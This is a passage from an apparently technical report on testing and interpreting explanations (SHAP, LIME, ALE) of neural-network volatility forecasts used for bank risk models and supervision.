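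These SHAP values are easy to misread because a positive one can mean lower measured volatility. They explain the score from which the network calculates an interval's weight. A higher score for a quiet interval takes weight away from busier ones, which lowers the day's volatility measure.

Chan and Chan also retrained the network without each group of inputs in turn. QLIKE rose by 4.5% without the time of day and by 4.0% without the comparison with neighbouring intervals. These results are better evidence of the inputs' usefulness than the SHAP values, which cover three currencies and one training run for each. The extra weight late in the day may partly reflect where the day ends in universal time, so it may not apply to shares.

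The lower weight on isolated spikes fits an older idea in econometrics, that sudden jumps are less useful than sustained movement for predicting future volatility. CHAR already uses that idea. The network goes further by learning the adjustment from the data, and the explanation lets a validator compare that adjustment with CHAR's simpler rule.

### Differences between recurrent networks

An LSTM is one type of recurrent network. A GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a simpler version with fewer gates, and a basic recurrent network has no gates. Two studies of financial prices suggest that these designs use the same data differently. Neither study forecasts volatility, so their rankings of inputs do not apply directly to volatility forecasts.

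Freeborough (2022), in *Investigating explainablity methods in recurrent neural network architectures for financial time-series data*, trained a basic recurrent network, an LSTM and a GRU on S&P 500 data. Freeborough examined them using integrated gradients and by removing some inputs, shuffling them and adding noise. The GRU made the most use of older data, while the basic network showed no long-term memory. The LSTM ignored most of its input but drew finer distinctions within the part it used.

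Ignoring old data may do little harm when forecasting a price, because the latest price is usually the best guide to the next. In a volatility model it would be a warning sign, because the weekly and monthly averages in HAR carry useful information. A validator can check for this in a volatility LSTM by changing all inputs older than a week. If the forecast never changes, the bank could give the network a shorter history or choose another design.

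Giudici, Piergallini and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence methods for financial time series*, forecast Bitcoin's price from its own past and five other market prices, using data from 2016 to 2018. They measured each input's importance with Shapley–Lorenz values, which show how much each input contributes to the inequality among all of a model's predictions, measured as the Gini coefficient measures income inequality. This gives a global explanation on a scale that doesn't depend on the forecast's units. The table compares an LSTM, a GRU and an autoregressive network, which has no recurrent memory. The errors are for prices rescaled to between 0 and 1.

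| | Autoregressive network | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar–euro rate | 0.121 | 0.057 | 0.030 |
| Dollar–yuan rate | 0.071 | 0.023 | 0.046 |
| Gold | 0.024 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| S&P 500 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| Oil | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.040 |
| Typical forecast error | 0.136 | 0.056 | 0.044 |

The dollar–euro rate is the most important outside input for the LSTM but only the fourth for the GRU, even though both networks are fairly accurate. The GRU's ranking also changes with the length of the history: it relies most on the dollar–euro rate with 15 days of data, but on the dollar–yuan rate and oil with 60. A difference between two designs may therefore come partly from their settings. A bank should compare several retrained copies of each network before attributing a difference to the design.

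*Is Bitcoin A Hedge Against Central Banking?* (2026) runs such a check by computing SHAP values for an LSTM over several training runs and test periods. It also keeps a separate attribution for each lag and, like Lis and colleagues, warns against reading SHAP values as causal effects.

### Whether explanations changed a model or a decision

In a 2024 review of 32 studies, Gunnarsson and colleagues looked specifically for the use of explanation methods, found them in few of the studies, and urged researchers to use them more often. The 2026 papers use explanation more ambitiously. Examples include Lis and colleagues' archive and Afzali and colleagues' study of networks that recover the parameters of option-pricing models. However, a few examples can't show what share of researchers now explain their forecasts.

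Many of the findings confirm what forecasters already knew: past volatility is the most important input, Bitcoin's price depends mostly on its own past, and earnings news matters for shares. These results are useful as a check, because a network that relied more on oil prices than on yesterday's volatility would need investigation, but they give a bank no reason to change a model that passes.

Neither news study relied on SHAP to answer its main question. Lis and colleagues judged the value of news by forecast errors. Rahimikia and colleagues used SHAP to explain one representative network for each type of news, but did not use the results to choose between networks.

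Giudici and colleagues suggest a simpler network for users who value explainability most, because outside prices account for more of its Bitcoin predictions. This is a poor rule for choosing a volatility model. Their score leaves out the contribution of Bitcoin's own past, so a volatility model scored the same way would look hard to explain because it relied on past volatility, as it should.

Replacing the network with a simpler model would be more valuable. *Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics*, subtitled *From Black-Box Forecasts to Effective Parametric Models*, forecasts returns and trading volume. A bank could try to move from a network to a parametric model for volatility too. If SHAP showed that a network's advantage over HAR came when both the latest day and the latest week were turbulent, developers could add an interaction between daily and weekly volatility to HAR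 and test whether the network was still more accurate.

An explanation can also justify removing inputs. In the random forest for Abbott Laboratories, the strongest news measure moved the forecast by 0.02 points on average, equivalent to about €2,900 of one-day VaR on a €100 million position, compared with about €810,000 for the latest volatility reading. A validator could reasonably ask the developers to refit the model without its 15 news inputs. Before agreeing to drop them, the validator should also check the largest attributions, because an input that moves the forecast by five points on one day a year and not at all on other days also averages 0.02.

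## Testing whether an explanation is right

If developers drop an input because its attribution is small, and the attribution is wrong, they may lose a useful input. The bank can compare a volatility forecast with realised volatility a day later, but it can never observe an input's true contribution to a network's output. Validators therefore have to test the explanation for particular faults, starting with the least demanding test. These tests check only whether the explanation describes the network correctly, so a correct description of a poor network would pass.

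### Checking the sum

The baseline forecast plus the attributions should equal the forecast the bank used. In the worked example, 15.5 + 12.5 + 6.0 + 0.45 gives 34.45%. This check takes one line of code, so the bank can run it on every forecast and test whether any gap is within a tolerance it set beforehand.

Uddin (2026) ran this check on card-fraud detection models in *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* For XGBoost, the attributions matched the output to within two millionths. Uddin estimated the LSTM's attributions by random sampling, and the typical gap was 0.038 on the model's log-odds scale, within the limit of 0.05 set in advance.

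A larger gap usually has a simple cause, such as too few samples, attributions computed from last month's network or an output expressed in logarithms. Passing the test shows only that the arithmetic is right. A tool that divided the 18.95 points equally among $D$, $W$ and $M$ would pass. Kernel SHAP passes even when it has sampled far too few subsets of inputs, because its regression forces the total to match.

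### Testing stability

An explanation is stable if it changes little when nothing important has changed. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) lists three things a tester can vary: the inputs, the model and the explanation tool's settings. A fourth is the tool's randomness, which is the easiest to test.

#### Repeated runs

The validator explains the same forecast several times with different random seeds and, if the tool uses a background sample, with different samples. LIME's explanations will differ because it draws new variations of the inputs each time. For Uddin's LSTM, two runs with different seeds and backgrounds ranked the top 20 inputs almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. If $D$ and $W$ swap places between runs, the analyst needs to use more samples or combine the lags into few enough groups for an exact calculation.

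#### Nearby days

Two days with almost the same inputs should usually have almost the same explanation. Alvarez-Melis (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measures this by the largest change in the attributions $\phi$ per unit of change in the inputs, within a small neighbourhood of the case:

$$L(x)=\max_{x'\ \text{near}\ x}\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

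In the worked example, raising $W$ from 25 to 26 adds 0.25 points to $D$'s attribution and 0.60 to $W$'s, a combined distance of 0.65. On a quiet day with $D$ and $W$ at 12, the same one-point rise changes only $W$'s attribution, by 0.35. The explanation is nearly twice as sensitive on the turbulent day, as it should be, because the formula is steeper there.

Alvarez-Melis found that LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but that their explanations of a small neural network varied greatly between neighbouring points. The network may be part of the cause. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) show mathematically in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* that the smoother a model is, the stronger the guarantee that SHAP and several other methods will explain similar inputs similarly. A validator who finds a sudden change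 in the attributions should therefore plot the forecast over the same small range. Threshold HAR's forecast moves by about three points at its threshold, and an explanation that didn't change there too would be wrong.

Uddin added random noise to the continuous inputs, equal to 1% of each input's usual variation. The LSTM's list of its ten most important inputs hardly changed. About two of the ten on XGBoost's list changed, which is consistent with decision trees' outputs changing in steps.

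#### Retrained networks

The validator next trains several copies of the network on the same data from different random starting points, and explains each copy's forecasts for the same days. Uddin compared three copies of each model using a score that equals 1 when all the rankings of inputs are identical. The LSTM scored 0.95 and a graph network, which links related transactions, scored 0.83. An earlier version of the study reported unstable LSTM attributions, but it used a different explanation method and a different definition of stability. A bank should therefore choose one method and one definition before it compares results over time.

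Volatility networks are likely to do worse on this test because $D$ and $W$ carry much of the same information. Suppose two copies of a network both forecast 34.45%, but the explanation for one attributes 12.5 points to $D$ and 6.0 to $W$, while the explanation for the other attributes 8.0 to $D$ and 10.5 to $W$. Each explanation may be correct for its own copy. But a risk manager shouldn't tell a trader that the latest day caused the rise if the explanation for an equally accurate copy attributes it to the week. The bank can average the copies' forecasts and attributions, or report the latest week as a single group.

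Stability doesn't show that an explanation is correct. A tool that assigned two-thirds of every rise to $D$, whatever the network did, would be perfectly stable. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested three methods on simple models whose correct explanations can be calculated. LIME appeared to be the least stable of the three, but its explanations were the closest to the correct ones.

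### Testing fidelity by replacing inputs

If an explanation ranks an input first, replacing that input should move the forecast a long way. The validator resets the top-ranked inputs to their baseline values and reruns the network, then does the reverse, keeping only those inputs and resetting the rest. For a set $T$ of top-ranked inputs and a baseline $x'$, the results as shares of the total change are

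$$C=\frac{f(x)-f(x'_T,\,x_{\text{rest}})}{f(x)-f(x')},\qquad S=\frac{f(x)-f(x_T,\,x'_{\text{rest}})}{f(x)-f(x')}$$

The share $C$, called comprehensiveness, should be high, and $S$, called sufficiency, should be low. In the worked example, resetting $D$ to 15 lowers the forecast from 34.45% to 19.45%, so $C$ is 79%. Keeping only $D$ gives a forecast of 25.5%, so $S$ is 47%. Resetting $M$ removes 2% of the change, so an explanation that ranked $M$ first would fail. The 15-point fall from resetting $D$ exceeds its attribution of 12.5 because SHAP gives $W$ half of the five points that $D$ and $W$ produce jointly.

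Testing a network with many inputs also requires a control, in which the validator replaces the same number of randomly chosen inputs. In Uddin's test on fraud cases, replacing the ten top-ranked of 445 inputs removed 38% of the LSTM's effect, while replacing ten random inputs removed about 2%. The ranking was clearly informative, but a chart of the top ten would have left out most of what drove the LSTM's output.

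The result depends on the replacement values. If the validator uses the same single baseline as an exact SHAP calculation, the test only repeats forecasts SHAP has already used, so it will reveal little beyond coding errors. A different baseline, such as a real quiet day from another year, makes the test more independent.

#### Impossible histories

Replacing inputs one at a time can create a history that could not have happened. Suppose the latest day's volatility is 90%, and the test resets $W$ to 15. The latest day is one of the five days in $W$, so the other four would have to average

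$$\frac{5\times15-90}{4}=-3.75$$

With a baseline of 15%, the calculation gives a negative volatility, which is impossible, whenever $D$ is above 75%. This affects explanations of a crash but not of an ordinary day.

Such inputs never occur in training or in use, so nothing ensures that the network's output for them is sensible, yet SHAP relies on that output. Suppose that on one day $D$ is 90, $W$ is 30 and $M$ is 20. This history is possible, because the other four days of the week average 15%. The example formula forecasts 74%, and SHAP attributes 41.25 points to $D$, 16.5 to $W$ and 0.75 to $M$.

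A second network could make the same forecast as the formula for every possible history, but give an output 20 points lower when $D$ is 90 and $W$ is 15, a combination that no history can produce. For this network, SHAP would attribute only 31.25 points to $D$ and 26.5 to $W$. Each explanation's attributions would still sum to the correct total, and the replacement test would support both explanations, because resetting $W$ lowers the formula's forecast by 27.75 points and the second network's by 47.75.

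The simplest remedy is to attribute the forecast to separate groups of days: the latest day, the four days before it and the 17 before those. Any combination of values for these groups is arithmetically possible, though some are unlikely, such as one calm day after a month of panic. In this example, the latest day receives 58.26 of the 58.5 points, the four days before it receive nothing and the older days receive 0.24. The result is the same for both networks because the calculation never uses an impossible history.

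#### Marginal or conditional values

Putting inputs in separate groups doesn't help when they depend on each other less exactly, as past volatility and the VIX do. Marginal SHAP can then combine a market crash with a VIX of 12, whereas conditional SHAP fills in a more likely value.

But conditional values can credit an input that the network ignores, which is a drawback in a fidelity test. They are also hardest to estimate when they matter most. To fill in the VIX on a day when $D$ is 90, the analyst needs data from similar days, and even a long history may contain only a few.

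In *Uncertainty and Explainability in Deep Rough Volatility*, Brigo, Huser and Leonte (2026) fill in missing inputs only from the 100 most similar cases in a large simulated data set. They acknowledge that this reduces the number of impossible inputs but does not eliminate them. A bank has only a few thousand days of real data, so for a day of record volatility, even the 100 most similar days would be much calmer.

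A validator should start with marginal values, computed separately for each group of days, and use conditional values as a secondary check. If an input matters only in the conditional values, its importance probably comes from its correlation with other inputs.

### When methods disagree

The validator can also explain the same forecast with SHAP, integrated gradients and LIME. The comparison is fair only if all three use the same output, input groups and baseline. The validator then increases the number of samples or steps, which shrinks any differences caused by numerical error. The remaining differences should follow from the methods' definitions. In the worked example, the definitions explain why LIME gives $D$ 15.0 points and SHAP gives it 12.5. A difference that the definitions don't explain may come from a coding error.

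Explanations of real models can differ much more. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) applied four explanation methods to one prediction by a tree-based model with 12 inputs. SHAP gave the first input a large share, while a method called DiCE ranked the ninth input highest. They argue that no test can establish which of two reasonable methods is "more correct", since each measures a different property of the model.

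A test can still rule out an uninformative explanation. In another experiment, Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier to 96% accuracy, then again on random labels. The two sets of SHAP charts were hard to tell apart. A bank can run the same test by shuffling the realised volatilities in the training data, retraining the network and showing both sets of charts to someone who doesn't know which is which. If that person can't identify the network trained on the unshuffled data, its charts are no evidence that it has learned anything useful.

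Disagreement between explanation methods can also be informative. Afzali and colleagues compared SHAP with νSHAP, which measures whether a group of inputs is enough to fix the output. They suggest several possible reasons for a difference, including overlapping information and odd reactions to artificial inputs. In a volatility network, overlap is the most likely reason. Changing $W$ alone may move the forecast even though the other inputs contain nearly everything useful in $W$. Retraining without $W$ would settle the question, because the forecast error would hardly rise if $W$ were redundant.

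Two explanation methods can agree and both be wrong, because they can share the same unsuitable baseline. Agreement between explanations of different models isn't a sign of a reliable prediction either. Uddin combined an LSTM and XGBoost, weighting them case by case according to how closely their attributions agreed. The combination scored 0.5045 on a measure of fraud detection, against 0.5025 for XGBoost alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

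### Networks with a known answer

Researchers can test explanation methods more directly by simulating data from a pricing model and training a network to estimate the model's parameters from that data. They can then use theory to identify which inputs should matter.

The Heston model, which Steven Heston published in 1993, lets volatility vary randomly around a long-run level. Its five parameters are the starting variance, the long-run variance, the speed at which variance returns to its long-run level, the volatility of volatility, and the correlation between price and volatility. Each has a recognisable effect on option prices. The starting variance mainly affects options that expire soon and have a strike near the current price, and the long-run variance mainly affects options with long maturities.

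#### The Heston study

Brigo, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability in deep learning for finance*, simulated 10,000 sets of 88 implied volatilities. They trained two networks to recover the parameters, one fully connected and one convolutional, a design common in image recognition.

LIME's results were often counterintuitive. The inputs it ranked as most important looked randomly scattered across strikes and maturities, and they could change from run to run. Shapley values broadly matched theory for the fully connected network. They matched less well for the convolutional network, where they marked some longer maturities as important for the starting variance. The convolutional network was also less accurate, with an average error of 6.5% for the starting variance, against 1.1% for the fully connected network. Its Shapley values may therefore have correctly described how it worked,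 even where they departed from theory.

Brigo and colleagues averaged the LIME and SHAP results over the same 1,500 cases, so their conclusion that global methods are more reliable than local ones rests on a comparison of two methods, not of local and global explanation. Preprocessing doesn't fully explain LIME's failure. The fully connected network's inputs were blends of several volatilities, which makes them hard to interpret one option at a time. But LIME's results also looked random for the convolutional network, whose inputs were not blended.

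#### The rough Heston studies

The rough Heston model makes volatility more jagged and adds a sixth parameter for the roughness. Yuan, Brigo and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Interpretability for Rough Volatility*, found that LIME and other local methods roughly agreed with SHAP on this model, though not on every parameter. For the long-run variance, SHAP pointed to fairly short maturities, contrary to theory, while DeepLIFT pointed to long ones. For the starting variance, SHAP's results matched theory, while DeepLIFT's looked random.

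In autumn 2026, Afzali and colleagues found broadly similar SHAP patterns in a network with about 1,500 parameters and one with about 376,000. They then retrained the larger network on only the short-maturity third of the inputs. Its average error fell from 0.00046 to 0.00039, though they note that this may partly be training variation. Retraining is better evidence than a SHAP chart that the dropped inputs were redundant, but it doesn't show that the original network ignored them.

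In the other, Brigo, Huser and Leonte trained networks to estimate a range of likely values for each parameter and used SHAP to explain how much the option data narrowed that range. They found that different options mattered most.

| Study | Model | Shortest maturity in the data | Most important options under SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brigo and colleagues, 2020 | Heston | 0.1 years | Short maturities, no clear pattern in strikes |
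| Yuan and colleagues, 2024 | Rough Heston | 0.6 years | Shortest maturity, low strikes |
| Afzali and colleagues, 2026 | Both | 0.02 to 0.6 years | Short maturities, strikes far from the current price |
| Brigo and colleagues, 2026 | Rough Heston | 5 trading days | Medium and long maturities, high strikes |

Part of the conflict comes from how the studies label maturities. The shortest maturity that Yuan and colleagues used was 0.6 years, well into the middle of the range in the last study. The difference between low and high strikes is real. The wider range of simulated parameters and the way the last study scales strikes by volatility are more likely causes than explaining a range instead of a single value. SHAP gave broadly similar results for single-value networks trained on the same data, so explaining a range probably isn't the cause. Even for one known model, the inputs that matter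 depend partly on the training data, and theory gives only a rough guide to the right explanation.

#### What carries over to forecasting

These results are a reason to distrust LIME on a network with many related inputs, and they give SHAP limited support. They don't show how accurate SHAP is for volatility forecasts. Simulated option prices largely determine the parameters used to generate them, whereas tomorrow's volatility also depends on news that hasn't happened yet. No theory specifies how many points of a forecast should come from the latest week.

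A bank can build a closer test of its own. It first applies the explanation tool to the worked-example formula, where the correct SHAP values against the calm baseline are 12.5, 6.0 and 0.45, so any other answer is an error in the tool. It then trains a network on the real past values of $D$, $W$ and $M$, with each day's outcome replaced by the formula's output plus random noise. This keeps the real overlap between the inputs. The bank can also add a series of random numbers as an input, which should receive almost no attribution.

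If the network's attributions differ from the formula's, the validator should first compare the two sets of forecasts, since the network may have learned something other than the formula. Passing the test shows that the method can work on data like these, but it may still fail on a pattern in real data that the formula lacks.

### When the bank gains from a favourable explanation

The tests above assume that the provider of an explanation wants it to be right. Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations fail when the provider and the examiner have opposing interests. An explanation is useful to an examiner only if it is true, but a complicated model has no single true reason for its output. The provider can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference data, and which of several models with similar predictions to use. It can pick a favourable explanation without saying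 anything false, and the examiner can't prove that another one is better.

Their main examples are decisions about individuals, such as refused loans, but the argument also applies to a bank's capital model. Under the older VaR-based rules, a forecast that is too low reduces the capital the bank must hold. Suppose a supervisor suspects that the network relies too much on earlier days, so that VaR rises too slowly in a crash. The bank could report that the weekly input accounts for 32% of today's rise in the forecast when measured from the calm baseline, or 25% when measured from yesterday's inputs. If it uses the calm baseline but separates the latest day from the four before it, the earlier days account for only 17%. All three figures are correct, but the bank would prefer to report 17% because it makes the network seem least reliant on earlier days.

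A bank could also train many networks and submit the one with the most reassuring charts. A dishonest developer could alter the network's output only for impossible histories, as in the example above. That would move ten points of attribution from one input to another without changing any real forecast.

Bordt and colleagues themselves mention the possible reply that someone who has to keep providing explanations has a reason to be honest, because a false one would damage trust later. Banks and supervisors deal with each other for decades, and a supervisor can withdraw permission to use a model. But these incentives only deter explanations that the supervisor can show to be false, and an explanation isn't false just because the bank chose a favourable baseline.

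It is more effective for the supervisor or the bank's validators to set the method, groups of inputs and baselines before anyone has seen the results. If the bank gives them the network and its records, which a rejected loan applicant does not have, they can also recompute the explanations themselves.

The most reliable safeguard is to test the forecasts directly. The supervisor can feed the network the history of a past crash and measure how many days VaR takes to rise. Bordt and colleagues similarly argue that an examiner who can test a model's predictions often has little need for its explanations. In a dispute over capital, a supervisor should use an explanation to decide what to test and treat the results as the evidence. Explanations are more trustworthy when developers use them to find faults in their own network, because the developers gain nothing from misleading themselves.

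### Repeating the tests in use

An explanation method that passed before approval can fail after the bank retrains the network or updates the software, or when the market behaves in a new way. The ECB expects a yearly review of explanation tools, which is too infrequent for a network that changes every month. The bank can run the sum check daily. It should run the stability and fidelity tests on every new version of the network, and the test with a known answer whenever the explanation software changes.

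For these checks the bank needs a fixed baseline, fixed settings and a fixed set of reference days that includes turbulent ones. If a new network's attributions differ from the old network's on the reference days, the market can't be the reason, because the inputs are the same. If the old network's attributions change on recent days, the cause is the market or the data feed.

Suppose a bank's March network is the formula from the worked example, and retraining between March and June raises the last coefficient from 0.02 to 0.03. The inputs $D$, $W$ and $M$ are 22, 20 and 17 on the March day and 40, 25 and 18 on the June day. The table shows $D$'s attribution in points, measured against the calm baseline.

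| | March day | June day |
|---|---|---|
| March network | 3.15 | 12.50 |
| June network | 3.33 | 13.75 |

Charts made at the time would show $D$'s attribution rising from 3.15 to 13.75 points. Averaging over the two possible orders of change attributes 9.9 points of the 10.6-point rise to the market and 0.7 to the retraining. The retraining adds 0.18 points on the calm March day but 1.25 on the turbulent June day, so a reference set with only calm days would have shown little of its effect.

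Whether a change deserves attention depends on how much attributions normally vary. The bank can measure this by training several copies of the network on the same data and recording the spread of $D$'s attribution on each reference day. If the copies typically differ by half a point, the developers need to explain a change of 1.25 points. The change may be justified, since a network just trained on data from a crash should perhaps respond more strongly to the next one. The validator can check this by comparing the old and new networks' forecast errors on turbulent days that neither has trained on.

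If the old network's attributions have shifted on recent days, the validator should check the data before concluding that the market has changed. A supplier may have changed how it calculates an input, or a price may be wrong. A background sample that rolls forward each month can also cause a false alarm because it changes the baseline.

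## Building an account of the whole model

A validator who approves a network is approving its future forecasts, and so needs to know how the network responds to each input over that input's whole range, especially in markets worse than any in the data. Tested attributions can explain the past year's forecasts one by one, but a bank cannot get a global explanation just by collecting these local ones.

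### Whether supervisors need local or global explanations

Vadrevu argues that auditors of a bank's capital assessment need explanations of individual capital figures, not summaries of average behaviour. SHARC therefore explains stressed VaR on a single day, and Vadrevu leaves averaged SHAP values to future research. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, associating global explanations with developers, validators and regulators, and local explanations with customers. The ECB asks for both global and local explanations. According to iason, it also wants them to be robust, accurate and usable by the people who oversee the model.

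Neither side supports its position with much evidence. Vadrevu cites no specific rule for what auditors require, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues have credit decisions in mind when they assign local explanations to customers. Most of the disagreement disappears once the decision is specified. An auditor who asks why a capital figure rose by a third on one day in March needs a local explanation, and an average over the year would not help. A supervisor deciding whether to permit the model has to judge how it will behave on future days. The ECB's position is therefore the most sensible for a bank, which will have to answer both questions about its model.

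### What averaging local explanations loses

The usual shortcut to a global explanation is to average the size of each input's attribution over many days:

$$I_j=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}|\phi_{j,t}|$$

Here $\phi_{j,t}$ is the attribution of input $j$ on day $t$. Suppose we use the formula from the worked example to forecast volatility on each day of a 250-day year. On 240 calm days, $D$ is 16 and $W$ and $M$ are 15. On the other ten, as on the day explained earlier, $D$ is 40, $W$ is 25 and $M$ is 18. The table shows each input's average absolute attribution in points, with every input's baseline set to 15.

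| Input | All 250 days | 240 calm days | 10 stressed days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ | 0.88 | 0.40 | 12.50 |
| $W$ | 0.24 | 0.00 | 6.00 |
| $M$ | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.45 |

The weekly input's average of 0.24 points does not describe any day in the year. A developer who saw only the first column might replace the weekly input with a constant 15 to simplify the model. On each stressed day, that would lower the forecast by 8.5 points and the VaR of a €100 million position by about €1.2 million.

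The sum check would not reveal the problem, because the three averages add up to 1.14 points, exactly the gap between the year's average forecast and the baseline forecast of 15.5%.

Averaging also cannot reveal behaviour that the sample does not contain. If $D$ rises to 80, $W$ to 60 and $M$ to 30, the formula forecasts 118%. The last term, the interaction between $D$ and $W$, contributes 58.5 points of this. On the calm days $W$ is exactly 15, so the interaction is zero, and adding more such days would not reveal it. It adds five points on each stressed day, but SHAP divides them equally between $D$ and $W$, so a bar chart does not show that they are a joint effect.

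Even the ranking of inputs can depend on the method. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that when inputs are highly correlated, importance measures based on marginal distributions often give drastically different results from those based on conditional distributions. Past volatilities are highly correlated, so a bank should state which kind of measure it used.

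### What an attribution cannot show about behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a stricter limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Someone who sees only an input's attribution from SHAP, integrated gradients or a similar method may do no better than guessing when predicting how the model would respond if that input changed.

Suppose two networks respond to $D$ in different ways, and $D$ does not interact with the other inputs. Network A's forecast rises by 0.5 points for every point of $D$ above 15. Network B's rises by 0.75 points until $D$ reaches 35, then falls by 0.5 points for every further point. At $D=40$ the attribution is the same for both:

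$$25\times0.5=12.5,\qquad 20\times0.75-5\times0.5=12.5$$

If the next day is slightly worse, network A raises its forecast and network B lowers it. A risk manager would want to know about that difference, but the two SHAP charts are identical. Conversely, two networks may respond identically to any $D$ between 35 and 45 but have different attributions because they behave differently at the baseline.

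#### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem covers attribution methods that are "complete" and "linear". A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the forecast and the average baseline forecast. Under a linear method, if the model is a sum of functions that each take one input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

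There are two further assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around today's value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. With $D$ at 40, a neighbourhood of 35 to 45 and a baseline of 15, this holds.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. It must include models that behave in any of the ways under comparison near today's value and follow simple piecewise linear shapes elsewhere. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, meet this condition at moderate size. An LSTM's curves are smooth, but a large one can approximate such shapes closely.

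Bilodeau and colleagues treat the problem as a statistical test. A validator who sees only the attribution must decide whether the forecast rises or falls with $D$ near today's value. Specificity is the probability of correctly clearing a rising network, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly flagging a falling one, each taken for the least favourable network of its kind. The theorem states that

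$$\text{specificity}\le1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss gets 50% on both. If the validator's rule flags every falling network at least 90% of the time, it will also flag some rising network at least 90% of the time.

#### How much this matters in practice

The result concerns the worst case, which a network trained on real volatility is unlikely to be. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found problems in simpler and more realistic settings. For curves of the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn at random, the attribution had the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time under the conditions they studied.

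They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether attributions could predict the effect of moving one input up or down, and whether a small change would matter at all. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain slopes and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, though not reliably. None of the data sets was a financial time series, so the size of the problem for volatility networks is unknown.

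The theorem applies to one attribution for one case. A validator who plots $D$'s attribution against $D$ over many days could tell the two networks apart, because network B's attribution would peak at 35. This works only if the data contain enough days on both sides of the peak.

Constraining the network so that higher past volatility never lowers the forecast can also help, because this rules out network B.

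Otherwise the remedy is to run the network. Bilodeau and colleagues show that if the forecast never changes by more than $L$ points per point of input, $n$ random trials within a range of width $\delta$ will detect an effect of at least $\varepsilon$ points with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

The test never reports an effect that does not exist. With $L=1$, a range of five points and an effect of half a point, 20 trials give a 98.8% probability of detecting the effect. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that move together. Ten inputs need roughly 20,000 trials, which are easy to run on a small volatility network, but 88 separate lags would need too many to be feasible.

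This is another reason to group lags, and *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a related one. It proves that standard attributions fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and proposes attributing outputs to groups of inputs instead.

### Attributions by market regime

The simplest improvement on a yearly average is to report calm and stressed periods separately. The analyst first defines the regimes with a rule that anyone can apply, such as "stressed if $D$ and $W$ are both above 20", then computes the attributions with one version of the network and one baseline, since pooling several versions mixes their responses. For each regime, the report should give the number of days and each input's average, average absolute and largest attribution.

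The rule for sampling stressed days should use observed volatility rather than the network's own forecast. If it selects days when the forecast was high, the sample will leave out every crisis the network missed, and those are the days a validator most needs to examine.

In the example, this is enough to keep the weekly input in the account, since its attribution is 6.0 points in the stressed regime. But ten stressed days may all belong to one episode, in which case the validator can learn little from them about a crisis with a different cause. The regime table also shows only the size of each contribution, not whether the response to $D$ is a straight line, a curve or a plateau.

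### Curves for single inputs

#### Partial dependence

A partial dependence curve shows the average forecast as one input changes. Jerome Friedman introduced it in 2001. To find its value at $D=40$, the analyst sets $D$ to 40 on every day in the sample, leaves the other inputs as they were, reruns the model and averages the forecasts:

$$\hat f_{PD}(d)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(d,W_i,M_i)$$

For the 250 days in the example, the average is 16.1% at $D=16$ and 25.9% at $D=40$. Above $D=15$, the curve is a straight line with a slope of 0.408. This slope is close to the calm-day slope of 0.4 and well below the true stressed-day slope of 0.6, because 240 of the 250 days are calm.

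Partial dependence has a more serious fault, which *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) describes in detail. When inputs are correlated, the method relies on combinations far from any in the model's training data. At $D=80$, the example curve averages the forecasts for 250 histories, and 240 of them combine a latest day of 80% with a weekly average of 15%. Such histories are impossible, so a network's forecasts for them may be meaningless.

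One partial remedy is to draw a separate line for each day instead of the average. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that these individual conditional expectation plots can reveal differences that the average hides. In the example, 240 lines would have a slope of 0.4 above 15 and ten would have a slope of 0.6. The plot still includes the impossible histories, so the analyst should end each line where those histories begin.

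#### Accumulated local effects

Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), changes each day's input only slightly. The analyst:

1. divides the observed range of $D$ into intervals, usually with about the same number of days in each;
2. takes the days that fall in an interval and runs the model twice for each, with $D$ at the top and at the bottom of the interval and the other inputs unchanged;
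3. averages the differences within each interval;
4. adds up these averages from the lowest interval to the highest, then shifts the curve so that its mean is zero.

For edges $z_0,z_1,\dots$ and a value $d$ in interval $k(d)$, the curve before the final shift is

$$\hat f_{ALE}(d)=\sum_{k=1}^{k(d)}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in N_k}\big[f(z_k,W_i,M_i)-f(z_{k-1},W_i,M_i)\big]$$

where $N_k$ is the set of $n_k$ days in interval $k$. Each difference compares two forecasts for the same day, so the effects of $W$ and $M$ on their own cancel out. A plain average of the forecasts made on days when $D$ was near 40 would not do this, because $W$ and $M$ are also high on such days. The table compares the three calculations for a rise in $D$ from 16 to 40.

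| Calculation | Rise in forecast, points | Values of $W$ and $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 9.8 | Those of all 250 days, mostly calm |
| ALE, with one interval from 16 to 40 | 14.4 | Those of the ten stressed days |
| Difference between average forecasts | 18.55 | Higher when $D$ is higher |

The ALE figure is the most useful to a risk manager because it measures the effect of $D$ in the weeks when $D$ was actually high. With real data, the analyst would use many narrow intervals instead of one wide one.

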